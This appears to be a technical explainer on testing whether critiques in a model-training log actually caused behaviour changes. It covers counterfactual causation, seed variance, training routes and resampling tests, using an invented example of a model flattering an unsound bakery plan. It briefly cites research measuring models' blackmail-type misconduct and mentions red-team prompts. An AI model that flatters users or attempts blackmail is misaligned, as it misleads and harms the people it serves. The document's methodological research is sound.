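# Verifying whether recorded critiques caused the behavior changes attributed to them

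## What a critique log records and what it would have to prove

In language model training, a critique is a judgment of a model's answer that a person or a model writes during training. In some methods, a model reads the critique and revises the answer, and developers often train only on the revision. The critique log stores the prompts, answers, critiques, revisions and scores from such a run. Because the log is in plain language, people often read it as an account of why the model's behavior changed. That causal claim may be right, but testing it requires more than the log.

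### An example entry

In an invented example, entry 4,127 in a log of 20,000, a user who wants to open a bakery expects to pay $4,000 a month in rent and make $3,500 in sales, and asks what the model thinks. The model answers that the plan sounds wonderful and that passion like this makes small businesses succeed. The critique reads: "The model praised the plan without mentioning that the rent alone exceeds expected sales. This misleads a person who is about to spend their savings." In the revision, the model drops the compliment, points out that the shop would lose $500 a month before paying for flour or wages, and suggests looking for cheaper premises.

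Some months later, an auditor compares the finished model with the version before training. The old version often flattered people about bad plans, and the new one rarely does. The auditor searches the log, finds the bakery entry and writes, "The model stopped praising unsound plans because of critique 4,127." That claim could be false even if everything in the entry is accurate.

### How training changes a model

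A language model computes its answers from its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that together fix how likely each next word is, given the text so far. Training consists of changing those numbers. The loss is a measure of how badly the model does on an example; when developers want the model to imitate a text, the loss is high if the model gives that text a low probability. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The training program then moves every weight a small distance the other way. In its simplest form, one step is

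θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · g(t)

where θ(t) stands for all the weights at step t, g(t) for the gradient on a small batch of examples, and η for the step size.

Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of this on a chosen set of examples, such as 20,000 prompts paired with their revisions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on preference labels to predict which answers a judge would prefer. Each label records that a judge chose one answer over another. *JudgmentBench* (2026) counts these pairwise judgments and rubrics (written scoring criteria) as the two main kinds of supervision for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

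All of these updates operate on numbers, so the critique's sentence about misleading a person with savings at stake can change the weights only by altering a text or score that the program uses to compute a gradient.

### What "because" means

The usual way to make the auditor's "because" precise goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. In Lewis's account of 1973, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out, a cause makes "a difference from what would have happened without it". What would have happened without it is the counterfactual: here, what the model would have done had a stated part of its training been different. For training runs this gives

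effect = E[behavior | trained with the log as it was] − E[behavior | trained with a stated change to it]

Behavior here means one number measured on the finished model, such as the share of unsound plans it praises. E means the average over seeds, the starting numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as the order of the examples. If models trained with the full log praise 10% of unsound plans on average, and models trained without any critiques praise 30%, the critiques' effect is −20 percentage points.

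The comparison uses averages because two training runs on identical data produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. When the change is the removal of an example, the paper calls the difference in averages "mean influence". Lewis similarly held that a cause of a chancy event need only have made that event much more probable. But an average can miss a change in spread. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions vary widely.

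Training runs that differ only in their random seed can vary by more than the effects under study. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their benchmark. That range of 7.7 points exceeded every difference between datasets and training recipes that they had been trying to explain. They calculated that reliably detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs on each side of the comparison, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They did not have the resources for either. Changing the seed can also change which cause ranks as most important. In *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026), a study of image generators, models retrained with different seeds agreed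 only 25% of the time on which cluster of training images mattered most for a given picture, compared with about 8% by chance.

As Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC*, an average over seeds describes a training procedure and doesn't show how one specific model would have turned out on other data. The auditor, however, wrote about "the model", meaning the one in use. *MAGIC* holds the starting weights and the data order fixed, so that the same data always gives the same model and any difference comes from the data. For a deployed model, this specific effect may be what people care about. But a difference found under one seed may shrink or reverse under another, so a finding about critiques that anyone hopes to rely on in the next training run needs the average.

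The other half of the definition, the "stated change", matters just as much, because deleting all critiques, replacing their words and deleting one entry can have different effects. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws the general lesson from earlier work on attribution that researchers should decide what quantity they want to estimate before choosing a method to approximate it.

### Four claims inside one sentence

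The auditor's sentence runs together at least four claims, each of which calls for its own comparison.

| Claim | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| The critique stage mattered | Retrain without the critique stage |
| The content of the critiques mattered | Retrain with every critique still in place but with irrelevant or generic text |
| The reason a critique states is what the model learned | Test the model on cases where the stated reason and its rivals predict different answers |
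| Entry 4,127 mattered | Retrain without that entry alone |

Suppose the developers replace all 20,000 critiques with "This answer could be better", produce new revisions, retrain, and find that the model praises unsound plans just as rarely as before. Then the critique stage was needed to remove the flattery, but the remark about rent and savings was not, because asking for a second draft was enough. Something similar happens when models revise their answers. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) gave models critiques of varying detail on problems they had failed in all four attempts, and the models solved some of these problems even when the critique contained only a verdict of right or wrong. This result makes the possibility credible but doesn't show how often it occurs in training, because the experiment tested rewriting and even a bare verdict carries some information.

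*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a training pipeline at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that produced conversations in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas. In the last step, Claude reviewed each conversation beside the relevant part of its constitution, a document of principles, and rewrote the response. Kutasov and colleagues tested this step with an ablation, which is a training run repeated with one component removed or replaced. The model trained without the step misbehaved in 19% of tests that offered opportunities for misconduct such as blackmail, compared with 1% for the model trained with it. This is strong evidence that the step mattered, but the ablation removed the wording of the review, the constitution's text and the second draft together, so the result doesn't establish which of them reduced the misbehavior.

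Suppose instead that the flattery returns with generic critiques. Then the content of the original critiques mattered, but the model may have learned to find fault with every business plan rather than learning the reason the critique gave. The original bakery example can't distinguish these possibilities, since both lead to the same revision. We could distinguish them by testing the model on a bakery plan with $9,000 in expected sales and modest costs, or on a weak poem whose author is about to pay to have it printed. A model that had learned the critique's reason would praise the bakery plan and warn the poet.

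Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, produced this kind of ambiguity on purpose. They wrote two documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one by affordability and the other by American values. They trained one copy of a small model on texts discussing the first document and another copy on texts discussing the second, then fine-tuned both on identical chats about cheese. Afterwards the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. A log of the cheese chats would be the same for both models and would not cover the earlier training that made them differ.

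Some evidence suggests that a reason has more effect when it appears in the training text. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model that was trained on math solutions with boxed final answers and mostly boxed its answers only in math. When the training responses also contained a sentence announcing the box, the model began boxing its answers to questions about gifts and general facts. That sentence gives little reasoning, however, and the model may just have been following what it had already written. Kutasov and colleagues saw a similar pattern with fuller reasoning. Training on examples of correct conduct lowered misbehavior from 22% to 15%, while examples that also included ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%. In the bakery entry, the general principle that praise can mislead appears only in the critique, so if developers train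 on the revision alone, the loss does not include it.

The model may have learned exactly what the critique in entry 4,127 states, but not from that entry. Hundreds of other entries may correct flattery about restaurants, novels and job applications, and the model would learn the same thing from them if the bakery entry were removed. Philosophers call this overdetermination when several causes are each enough, and preemption when one cause acts and a backup would otherwise have produced the same effect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of preemption, two assassins set out to kill a dictator, and the second holds fire on seeing the first one shoot. The dictator would have died either way, but the first assassin is plainly a cause of the death.

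An early entry may teach most of a lesson, leaving the loss on similar later entries low and their gradients small. Without the early entry, the later ones would have larger gradients and teach more of the lesson. The leave-one-out effect, the change in behavior when developers remove one example and retrain, would then be near zero even for an entry that contributed a great deal in the actual run. This is a drawback of the counterfactual definition, but an auditor can still use it to learn what deleting the entry would have changed.

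The four claims get harder to establish down the table, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. A single odd entry could shift behavior without teaching the reason it gives. Irrelevant critiques could also make revisions worse than no critiques at all. Comparing real critiques with irrelevant ones would then show a difference even if the critique stage as a whole had achieved nothing.

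### Why the log cannot settle it, and why people trust it anyway

Entry 4,127 is identical in all of these scenarios. The log records the order and wording of events in a run that included the critiques, but there is no record of the same run without them. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *8.2 Problem of causal inference*, a page of Stef van Buuren's textbook, illustrates it with a patient, Joyce, who lives four more years on the standard treatment and would have died after one year with a new surgery. Nobody can observe both outcomes. Van Buuren credits the point to Rubin (1974) and Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). Auditors of AI training are better placed than doctors here, because a developer who has kept the data, the code and the starting weights can run the training again with the critiques changed, although this is expensive.

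An experiment by Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, shows how little the text of a critique need reveal about its use. A judge model gave each answer a rating from 1 to 10 and also wrote a short critique of what the answer lacked. The experimenters could train on the rating, on a score computed from the critique, or on a mixture:

reward = (1 − ζ) · R + ζ · WIM

R is the rescaled rating, and WIM is the similarity between numerical representations of the answer and the critique. The critique determined the training signal when ζ was 1. When ζ was 0, the judge still wrote critiques from the same instructions, but the training program did not use them. Someone reading only the critiques could not tell which kind of run they came from.

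Stranges and Yang call a rating interpretable in the limited sense that a person can inspect the critique behind it, which makes the source of a preference label "auditable". The critique explains the label but doesn't by itself explain why the model changed, and enthusiasts for written feedback tend to confuse the two. *Constitutional AI*, the 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues that made self-critique a well-known training method, argued that a short list of written principles would show developers' aims more clearly than tens of thousands of human labels. Even when the labels are public, they reveal little about those aims because nobody can take in their combined effect. This is a good argument about aims, but training can fail to achieve a published aim, or achieve it by some other means. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) similarly calls written criteria "inherently interpretable and editable",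 in contrast to opaque weights. *RubricOpt* (2026) presents its criteria as "inspectable training artifacts" with an evidence trail for each edit. It also warns that the model under diagnosis proposes the edits and may reinforce its own biases, and it measures the resulting behavior without using the criteria.

Readable explanations also make people more likely to accept an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates an AI's answers to hard science and math problems, half of them correct. Participants who saw only the answer judged it correct 57.3% of the time, compared with 66.0% for those who also saw an explanation arguing for it. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 61% to 75%. Judging by the published figures, acceptance of wrong answers also rose, from about 53% to 58%, a small difference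 with 25 people in each group. Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative, which is a little strong, since accuracy also rose, from 53.8% to 58.3%. Explanations that argued both for and against the answer raised accuracy further, to 60.4%, and left overall acceptance at 57.3%.

Those participants were judging answers, and nobody appears to have run the same study on auditors reading critique logs, but the risk looks similar. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a model's account of its own prediction can convince readers while leaving out the factors that produced it. The critique itself may also be wrong. *SpeechCritic* (2026), which trained an AI judge of recorded speech, found that persuasive rationales could accompany incorrect verdicts.

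### Fixing the measure first

Before any retraining, the auditor has to define a numerical measure of "praising unsound plans". For the bakery case, this could be the share of answers that praise a plan without naming its main fault, over a fixed set of plans with known faults, some about business and some not. Testing a matching set of sound plans would show whether the model had merely become harsh. The auditor also has to fix who or what judges the answers, how many answers to sample for each plan, and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word.

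Such details can decide the result. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on harmless data and measured how often they then complied with harmful requests. In the most extreme case, one model scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, with the same data and settings. A higher temperature raised the average score for one family of models and made no clear difference for the other. For a Llama model, compliance grew with further training, while the average toxicity of its responses changed much less. An auditor could therefore report a marked decline in safety or almost none, depending on which of these two reasonable measures they chose.

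Kirouane and Petrocheilos nearly missed their main result for this reason. Their fine-tuning had almost no effect on accuracy, and they built five more datasets to fix a problem that was mostly noise. But it had changed the language the models reasoned in. The original models never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 attempts, while the released fine-tuned models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time.

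An auditor who picks the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that moved. With twenty independent measures and the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" effect when nothing has changed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In a later reinforcement learning experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos wrote down their measures and thresholds before training, so they had to count one improvement of 9.1 points as falling short.

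### The order of the tests

With the claim and the measure settled, the work goes from cheap checks to expensive ones.

1. Trace the route from the critique to the weights. If the critique changed no trained text and no score, the auditor's sentence is false and the inquiry can stop.
2. Check whether the revision depends on the critique, by producing revisions again without it or with a different one in its place.
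3. Retrain with the critiques removed, and again with a content swap, which keeps each critique in place but gives it irrelevant or generic text. Both need several seeds.
4. Estimate the influence of single entries. Retraining 20,000 times is out of the question, so this step relies on training data attribution, the family of methods that assign a behavior to particular training examples. Influence functions, which use gradients to estimate what would happen if one example had less weight, belong to it.
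5. Check those estimates by actually retraining without some of the entries.
6. Where critiques became rewards, extend the analysis to the rollouts, the answers that the model generates during reinforcement learning and then trains on. Changing one early critique can change which answers the model produces later, and so the rest of its training data.
7. Where the inquiry starts from an unexpected behavior and nobody has a particular critique in mind, work backwards to candidate causes. Researchers can try out methods for this on planted behaviors, which they put into a model on purpose so that they know the cause in advance.

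## Tracing the route from critique to model weights

The auditor must first find out whether the training program used the text of critique 4,127, a number derived from it, text that a model wrote in response to it, or none of these. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey, arranges training methods along a "compression spectrum", from those that keep the whole critique to those that reduce it to a single number. But a method's name is only a rough guide to what happened in a run, and the training code and the files it loaded are better evidence. For example, the survey groups Constitutional AI with methods that generate many answers and keep the ones that pass a filter, whereas the original paper describes rewriting the answers and mentions no filter on the rewrites.

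Much of this training works on one string of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, with a loss of the form

L(θ) = − Σ m(t) · log π(z(t) | z(1), …, z(t−1))

Here π is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to token z(t) given all the tokens before it. The mask m(t) is 1 for tokens the model is trained to produce and 0 for the rest. A critique can therefore be a target, with its own tokens in the sum. It can also be context, which adds nothing to the sum but changes the probability of every token after it, or it can be missing from the string. An auditor who checks only the targets can't tell whether a critique was used as context or was missing.

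### Constitutional AI, supervised stage

*Constitutional AI* started from 182,831 red-team prompts, which are attempts to draw harmful answers out of a model. People wrote 42,496 of them and a language model wrote the other 140,335. A model trained only to be helpful answered each prompt, then criticized and rewrote its latest answer four times, producing 731,324 critiques in total. Each round used one of 16 principles, chosen at random, which supplied both the request for a critique and the request for a revision.

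The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the prompts and revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful. The model that changed was thus not the one that had written the critiques. For each revision, the loss is

L = − log π(revision | prompt)

The fine-tuning string contains neither the critique nor the first answer. The data column names in an open replication, Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), show this. Its fine-tuning set uses the initial prompt and the revision. A second set, for preference training, also omits the critique and pairs the revision as the better answer with the first answer as the worse one.

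Other things besides the critique shape a revision. For a sarcastic version of its model, Hugging Face kept the request to discuss whether the response was insensitive or sexist, and changed only the revision request, which became an instruction to call out such content sarcastically. The new tone came from the revision request, so an auditor would be wrong to credit the critiques. *Constitutional AI* gives an example in which the second critique calls an answer about shoplifting "perfect", but the model rewrote the answer anyway, changing "against the law" to "illegal" and adding a phrase about the cost of groceries.

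Because principles were assigned to prompts at random, a systematic difference between revisions made under two principles is an effect of the principles, not the prompts. That difference still combines the effects of the critique request and the revision request, and an auditor can measure it only if the log records which principle each step used.

The paper is also inconsistent about which revisions the researchers trained on. Its introduction describes training on the final revisions, while its methods section describes training on the revisions from all four steps. This matters for tracing because, if they used only the final ones, the first critique could affect the model only by changing the text that the later steps started from.

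### The revision-only argument

When developers train only on revisions, an auditor can sometimes rule out an effect without retraining. Let x be the prompt, y the first answer, c the critique and r the revision. The training program reads x and r, so two logs with the same prompts and revisions but different critiques give the same model, provided that the seed and everything else are the same. If we instead replace one critique and let the model write the revision again, holding the rest of the log fixed, the average behavior of the trained model is

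E[behavior | c] = Σ P(r | x, y, c) · E[behavior | r]

where the sum runs over every revision the model might write. The critique appears only in the first factor. So if a replacement critique c′ leaves that factor unchanged, meaning P(r | x, y, c′) = P(r | x, y, c) for every r, the two averages are equal and the wording of the critique had no effect. With several rounds of revision, r stands for the whole chain of revisions.

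The argument works in only one direction. If the revisions do change, the trained model may still behave the same way, because the change may not matter for the behavior in question. The premise also requires the text of the revisions to stay the same. *Constitutional AI* found that its large models' revisions scored about as well for harmlessness with a critique as without one, but similar scores don't show that the texts were alike.

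The argument also requires that the critiques did not affect training by another route. If the developers dropped every entry whose critique found no fault, the critiques determined which revisions the program trained on, and the argument fails even though the training file contains no critiques.

### Constitutional AI, reinforcement stage

In its second stage, *Constitutional AI* turned written judgments into preference labels. The fine-tuned model gave two answers to each red-team prompt, and another model, the feedback model, chose the less harmful one according to a randomly drawn principle. In one version, the feedback model first reasoned step by step in writing. The researchers kept only the probability p that it then gave to answer A, and used it to train a reward model R. The usual loss for this is

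L = − p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(d)), with d = R(x, A) − R(x, B)

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) turns the difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1.

The written reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, so p came out close to 0 or 1. Models trained on such confident labels gave extreme responses, so the researchers clamped p to between 40 and 60 percent, which turns 0.99 into 0.6 and 0.02 into 0.4. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, which means a reward gap d of ln(0.99/0.01), about 4.6, for an unclamped label of 0.99, and about 0.4 for the clamped label. After clamping, nearly every label was either 0.4 or 0.6, whether the case for the winner was strong or weak.

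The labels influenced the final model through a reward model, which learned from 182,831 comparisons labeled by the feedback model and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The reward model then scored new answers during reinforcement learning, where about three quarters of the prompts were also new. The feedback model had therefore not reasoned about the answers that updated the final model, so an auditor has to trace the connection through the reward model.

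### The same-score argument

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the information lost when a critique is reduced to a score. A critique that calls a response correct but redundant and one that calls a response compact but full of typos may both become a reward of 0.8. When only the score reaches the optimizer, which updates the model's weights, we can prove that such a difference in wording had no effect on the weights.

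Let S(c) be the score that goes with critique c, and let G be the function that computes an update from the current weights θ, the prompt x, the answer y and the score:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + G(θ(t), x, y, S(c))

If two critiques c and c′ have the same score, S(c) = S(c′), then G receives the same inputs and returns the same update. The next step starts from the same weights and, with the same seed, draws the same prompts and answers. This applies at every step, so we could replace each critique in the log with any other that has the same score and the finished model would be identical. The same holds for a reward model trained on labels, because identical labels produce an identical reward model, which then gives identical scores.

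Suppose the critique of the bakery answer led to a score of 3 out of 10, and "Too gushing" would have led to the same score. Then the remark about rent and savings had no effect on the model, however sensible it was. But the proof covers only changes to the critique that don't change the score. A different critique could have led to a different score if the judge wrote the critique first, but not if it wrote the score first, because a language model produces text in order. The log should therefore preserve the order of the judge's output.

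Even a changed score can leave the update as it was. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's update depends on its advantage. In the simple form that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use, the advantage of answer i is

A(i) = r(i) − mean of the group's rewards

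With rewards of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the mean is 0.5 and the advantages are 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. If a harsher judge took 0.2 off every reward, the advantages would be the same. If all the answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

This can make good critiques useless. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, train a model on its revisions without the critique in view and weight each revision by a score:

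update ∝ A · ∇ log π(revision | prompt)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. If A is the revision's reward minus the average reward of all revisions in the group, the update is zero whenever every revision is correct. If helpful critiques give each of eight revisions a 95% chance of being correct, this happens about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). The log would then contain an accurate critique and a successful revision for each answer, even though none of them changed the model. Song and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the average reward of the first answers instead, so that a revision counts for more when the model could not solve the problem unaided.

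### Critique Fine-Tuning

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, put the critique itself into the loss as the target:

L = − log π(critique | prompt, answer)

Their main training sets each contained 50,000 critiques that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote of existing answers to questions in mathematics, science and other subjects. In the set they used most, drawn from educational websites, GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct. Some of its critiques were mistaken, and the model being trained learned to produce those too. Neither exclusion argument applies, because any change to a critique's wording directly changes the loss.

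It is unclear how learning to write critiques affects the model's answers. Training on entry 4,127 in this way would make the model more likely to point out the missing rent when it is shown the flattering answer and asked for a critique. The loss does not cover what the model tells the next hopeful baker, so the model could become a good critic and still flatter people. Wang and colleagues found that training on critiques improved their models' problem solving in mathematics, but an audit of flattery would have to establish separately that learning to critique flattering answers changes the answers the model gives.

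### Critiques as context for a refined answer

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, use a larger model as a teacher. The student model answers a question, and the teacher criticizes that answer and writes a refined one. The student then trains with the loss

L = − log π(refined answer | prompt, flawed answer, critique)

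The critique can affect the weights here both by influencing what the teacher writes, as in Constitutional AI, and by being in the student's context when the program computes the gradient. Two runs with identical refined answers but different critiques would therefore produce different updates. The revision-only argument does not apply, even though the targets might look the same as in a Constitutional AI file.

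When people use the student model, it receives only the prompt, without a critique. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues describe the result of training as internalized error correction, and their models did get better at answering plain prompts. But the loss is never computed on a plain prompt, and a model could also lower it by getting better at obeying critiques. Tayal and colleagues warn that such models may learn to follow critiques even when the critiques are wrong. Song and colleagues found a related problem in reinforcement learning. When they simply rewarded a model over a first answer, a critique and a second answer, the second answers improved but the first answers hardly did. They also point out that this objective would remain well defined if meaningless tokens replaced the feedback, since the model could learn to ignore them. An auditor therefore has to measure behavior without a critique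 in the prompt.

### Distillation from a teacher that sees the critique

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and a teacher supplies, at each position, its own probabilities for the next token. The student trains to match them. In the critique-based version, the teacher has the critique in its context and the student does not:

L = Σ KL( π(· | x, y(<t)) ‖ π_T(· | x, c, y(<t)) )

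The sum runs over token positions t. π_T is the teacher, y(<t) is the answer up to position t, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a token that the student actually wrote, the update has roughly the weight

A(t) = log π_T(y(t) | x, c, y(<t)) − log π(y(t) | x, y(<t))

A positive weight raises the token's probability and a negative weight lowers it. Suppose the student gives the word "wonderful" in the bakery answer a probability of 0.30, and the teacher, with the critique in its context, gives it 0.03. The weight is ln(0.03/0.30), or about −2.3. Words to which the teacher and student give similar probabilities get a weight near zero. The critique therefore affects which words in the answer the update targets, which a single score for the whole answer cannot do.

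The teacher can be the same model with a longer prompt. In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, the model is asked for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With that feedback in its prompt, the model's predictions differ from its first attempt mainly at a few tokens. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses the method in a commercial model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model calling a tool that does not exist. A short hint, such as a list of the available tools, is added to the teacher's context at that turn. The distillation loss applies only to that turn, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole rollout. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has the student read the critique and rewrite its solution from the last error onwards. The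 teacher then scores the rewritten part with the critique in its context, and the student trains on that part without the critique. The critique therefore affects both the text the student trains on and how much each token counts in training.

The direction of the update need not match the meaning of the critique. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, examined token weights in a small math model. When the critic wrote something like "This step is correct" without repeating the step, the teacher's predictions drifted away from the student's wording. The weights on the correct step were then mostly negative, so the update made a step the critic had approved less likely. The problem went away when the critic copied the correct steps word for word. They suggest that the teacher was continuing text it had just seen, which is plausible but remains a hypothesis.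 Their evidence is plots of individual answers, which show that the reversal can happen but not how often.

Some logged critiques never reach the teacher. The prompt template that Hübotter and colleagues use replaces the environment's feedback on a failed attempt with a correct solution from another attempt at the same question, so the log may contain feedback that was not in the teacher's prompt. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* uses ordinary distillation, without the critique, when the critique contains no complete error. The critiques that are given to the student also include the reference answer, so an auditor could mistake the effect of revealing the answer for the effect of identifying the error. For these methods, the teacher's full prompt is the decisive record.

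### Feedback-conditional policies

Luo and colleagues turn the order around. They put the critique before the prompt and train the model to produce the answer that received it:

L = − log π(answer | critique, prompt)

This method trains the model on its original answers without revising them. The bakery entry would train the model to praise the plan when the prompt follows a complaint that the model praised a plan without mentioning the rent. Bad answers are useful for training because the critique labels them as bad. After training, users get good answers by putting a favorable critique before their question. On a set of math problems, the trained model got 68.5% right after a fully positive critique and 17.1% after a fully negative one, compared with 63.8% for the original model.

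Whether the model still flatters people therefore depends on the text before the prompt, which the auditor has to keep fixed. In the second stage of training, the auditor also has to distinguish between two pieces of feedback in each entry. The model writes its answer after a favorable critique drawn from a pool, a judge writes a new critique of that answer, and the loss uses the new critique. The method trains without numerical rewards, but Luo and colleagues selected the favorable critiques in the pool by their scores, so scores still influenced which answers the model wrote.

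### What remains open for each route

Developers can combine these routes. Song and colleagues' second method adds a loss for predicting the critique, and *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) adds a similar loss to distillation for agents (models that act through tools). In a combined run, the revision-only and same-score arguments hold only if no other part of the loss uses the critique. The table assumes each route is used alone. Its third column refers to the four claims in the auditor's sentence, about the critique stage, the critiques' content, the stated reason and the single entry.

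| Route | Text in the loss | Claims that remain possible | Fields the log must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on revisions | Revision, with the prompt as context | All four, but content and reason only as far as the critique changed the revision | First answer, critique, both requests, principle, every revision, and which revisions the program used |
| Preference label or score | No critique text; only answers, with a label or score attached | Stage and single entry; content only where it changed a label or score; reason only as a pattern across many of them | Answers compared, judge's full output in order, labels before and after clamping, reward model version, rollouts and their scores |
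| Critique Fine-Tuning | Critique | All four, if learning to criticize also changes the model's answers | Prompt, answer, exact critique, mask |
| Critique as context | Refined answer, with the flawed answer and critique as context | All four, if the change persists when no critique is present | The full string in order, mask, teacher version |
| Distillation | Student's own answer or rewrite, with token weights from a teacher that sees the critique | All four, though an update may run against the critique's meaning | Teacher's full prompt and version, student's tokens, token weights, which positions the loss covered |
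| Feedback-conditional policy | Original answer, with the critique as context | All four, but only for a stated text in front of the prompt | Critique used in the loss, critique used to generate the answer, the text placed before prompts in use |

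## Checking whether the revision depends on the critique

When a critique could affect the weights only through a revision, the auditor can test, without training a model, whether the revision depended on the critique. The auditor reruns the model that wrote the revision on the same prompt and first answer, sometimes with the recorded critique and sometimes without it. If the model fixes the fault just as often without the critique, it would probably have made the logged change anyway.

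### The resampling test

The test needs the original reviser, meaning the same model version with the same revision request, example dialogues and temperature. The auditor draws a random sample of log entries and has the model write several revisions of each under four conditions:

- with the recorded critique
- with no critique, so that the revision request directly follows the first answer
- with a critique that belongs to another prompt
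- with a generic critique, such as "This answer could be better"

Each condition needs more than one revision, because two revisions can differ even when their prompts are identical. The substituted critiques should also be about as long as the recorded ones, since prompt length could itself affect the revision. İşcan (2026) studied which parts of the feedback help small models repair their own programs in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, but did not claim that the content of the failing code helped, because including it also lengthened the prompt.

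Before generating anything, the auditor turns the fault named in the recorded critique into a yes-or-no question. For the bakery entry, it could be "Does the answer tell the user that the rent exceeds the expected sales?" A person or a model then answers this question for every revision, in random order and without knowing the condition. This judge doesn't see the critique either, because seeing it could lead them to give credit for a repair that isn't there.

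The auditor also has to handle the revisions as the developers did. If they filtered some out, the auditor applies the same filter under every condition. If they revised each answer four times, the auditor regenerates the later rounds too, since a later critique may point out the same problem the missing one would have.

### A worked example

Suppose the auditor generates 20 revisions under each condition for the bakery answer and for each of 199 other entries. All the numbers in this table are invented.

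| Critique given to the reviser | Entry 4,127: revisions that mention the rent problem | All 200 entries: average share that repair the named fault |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 19 of 20 | 88% |
| Generic | 14 of 20 | 83% |
| None | 12 of 20 | 80% |
| From another prompt | 11 of 20 | 74% |

For entry 4,127, the auditor can compare 19 with 12 using Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often a gap this large would appear if the 40 revisions had been assigned to the two conditions at random. It would appear about 2% of the time, so the revision very likely depends on the critique.

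But the model also mentioned the rent problem in 12 of 20 attempts without the critique. We can't observe what each revision written with the critique would have said without it, but the counts limit the possibilities. Eight revisions fail without the critique and one fails with it. If we take these counts as exact, the critique was necessary for seven or eight of the 19 successful revisions, or about 40%. The recorded revision mentions the rent, so the chance that it does so because of the critique is less than even.

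For the log as a whole, the auditor should count entries rather than revisions, because 20 revisions of one answer have a lot in common. For each entry i, the auditor calculates

d(i) = share repaired with the recorded critique − share repaired with no critique

and averages over the entries. Here the average is 8 percentage points. If d(i) has a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 30/√200, or about 2.1, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 12 points.

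The generic critique, which only tells the model that its answer could be better, accounts for 3 of the 8 points, and the content of the recorded critiques accounts for the other 5. The comparison with critiques from other prompts gives a difference of 14 points, but 6 of those arise because an irrelevant critique made the revisions worse than no critique did. An auditor who ran only that comparison would overestimate how much the content of the critiques matters.

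A finding of no difference also needs careful interpretation. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) required error feedback to beat both a retry without feedback and a placebo that kept the feedback's form but not its content. On 40 hard coding cases, small models solved 10 with the real feedback and 12 with the placebo. İşcan warns that this is not evidence of equivalence. If we ignore that both conditions used the same cases, the 95% interval for the difference (real feedback minus placebo) runs from roughly −25 to +15 percentage points, so a substantial benefit remains possible.

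Even a precise finding of no difference in repair rates would not be enough for the revision-only argument, because the rest of the text could still differ. A stricter check is to train a classifier to predict whether the model had the critique when it wrote a revision. If the classifier beats chance on entries it was not trained on, the texts differ in some way, though perhaps not in a way that matters for flattery.

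### What Constitutional AI found

*Constitutional AI* includes an early test of this kind in its section "Are Critiques Necessary?" The researchers generated one set of revisions with the usual critiques and another by asking for revisions directly. A preference model, the paper's name for a reward model, then scored both sets for harmlessness. The critiqued revisions scored better for small models, but critiques made no noticeable difference for large models.

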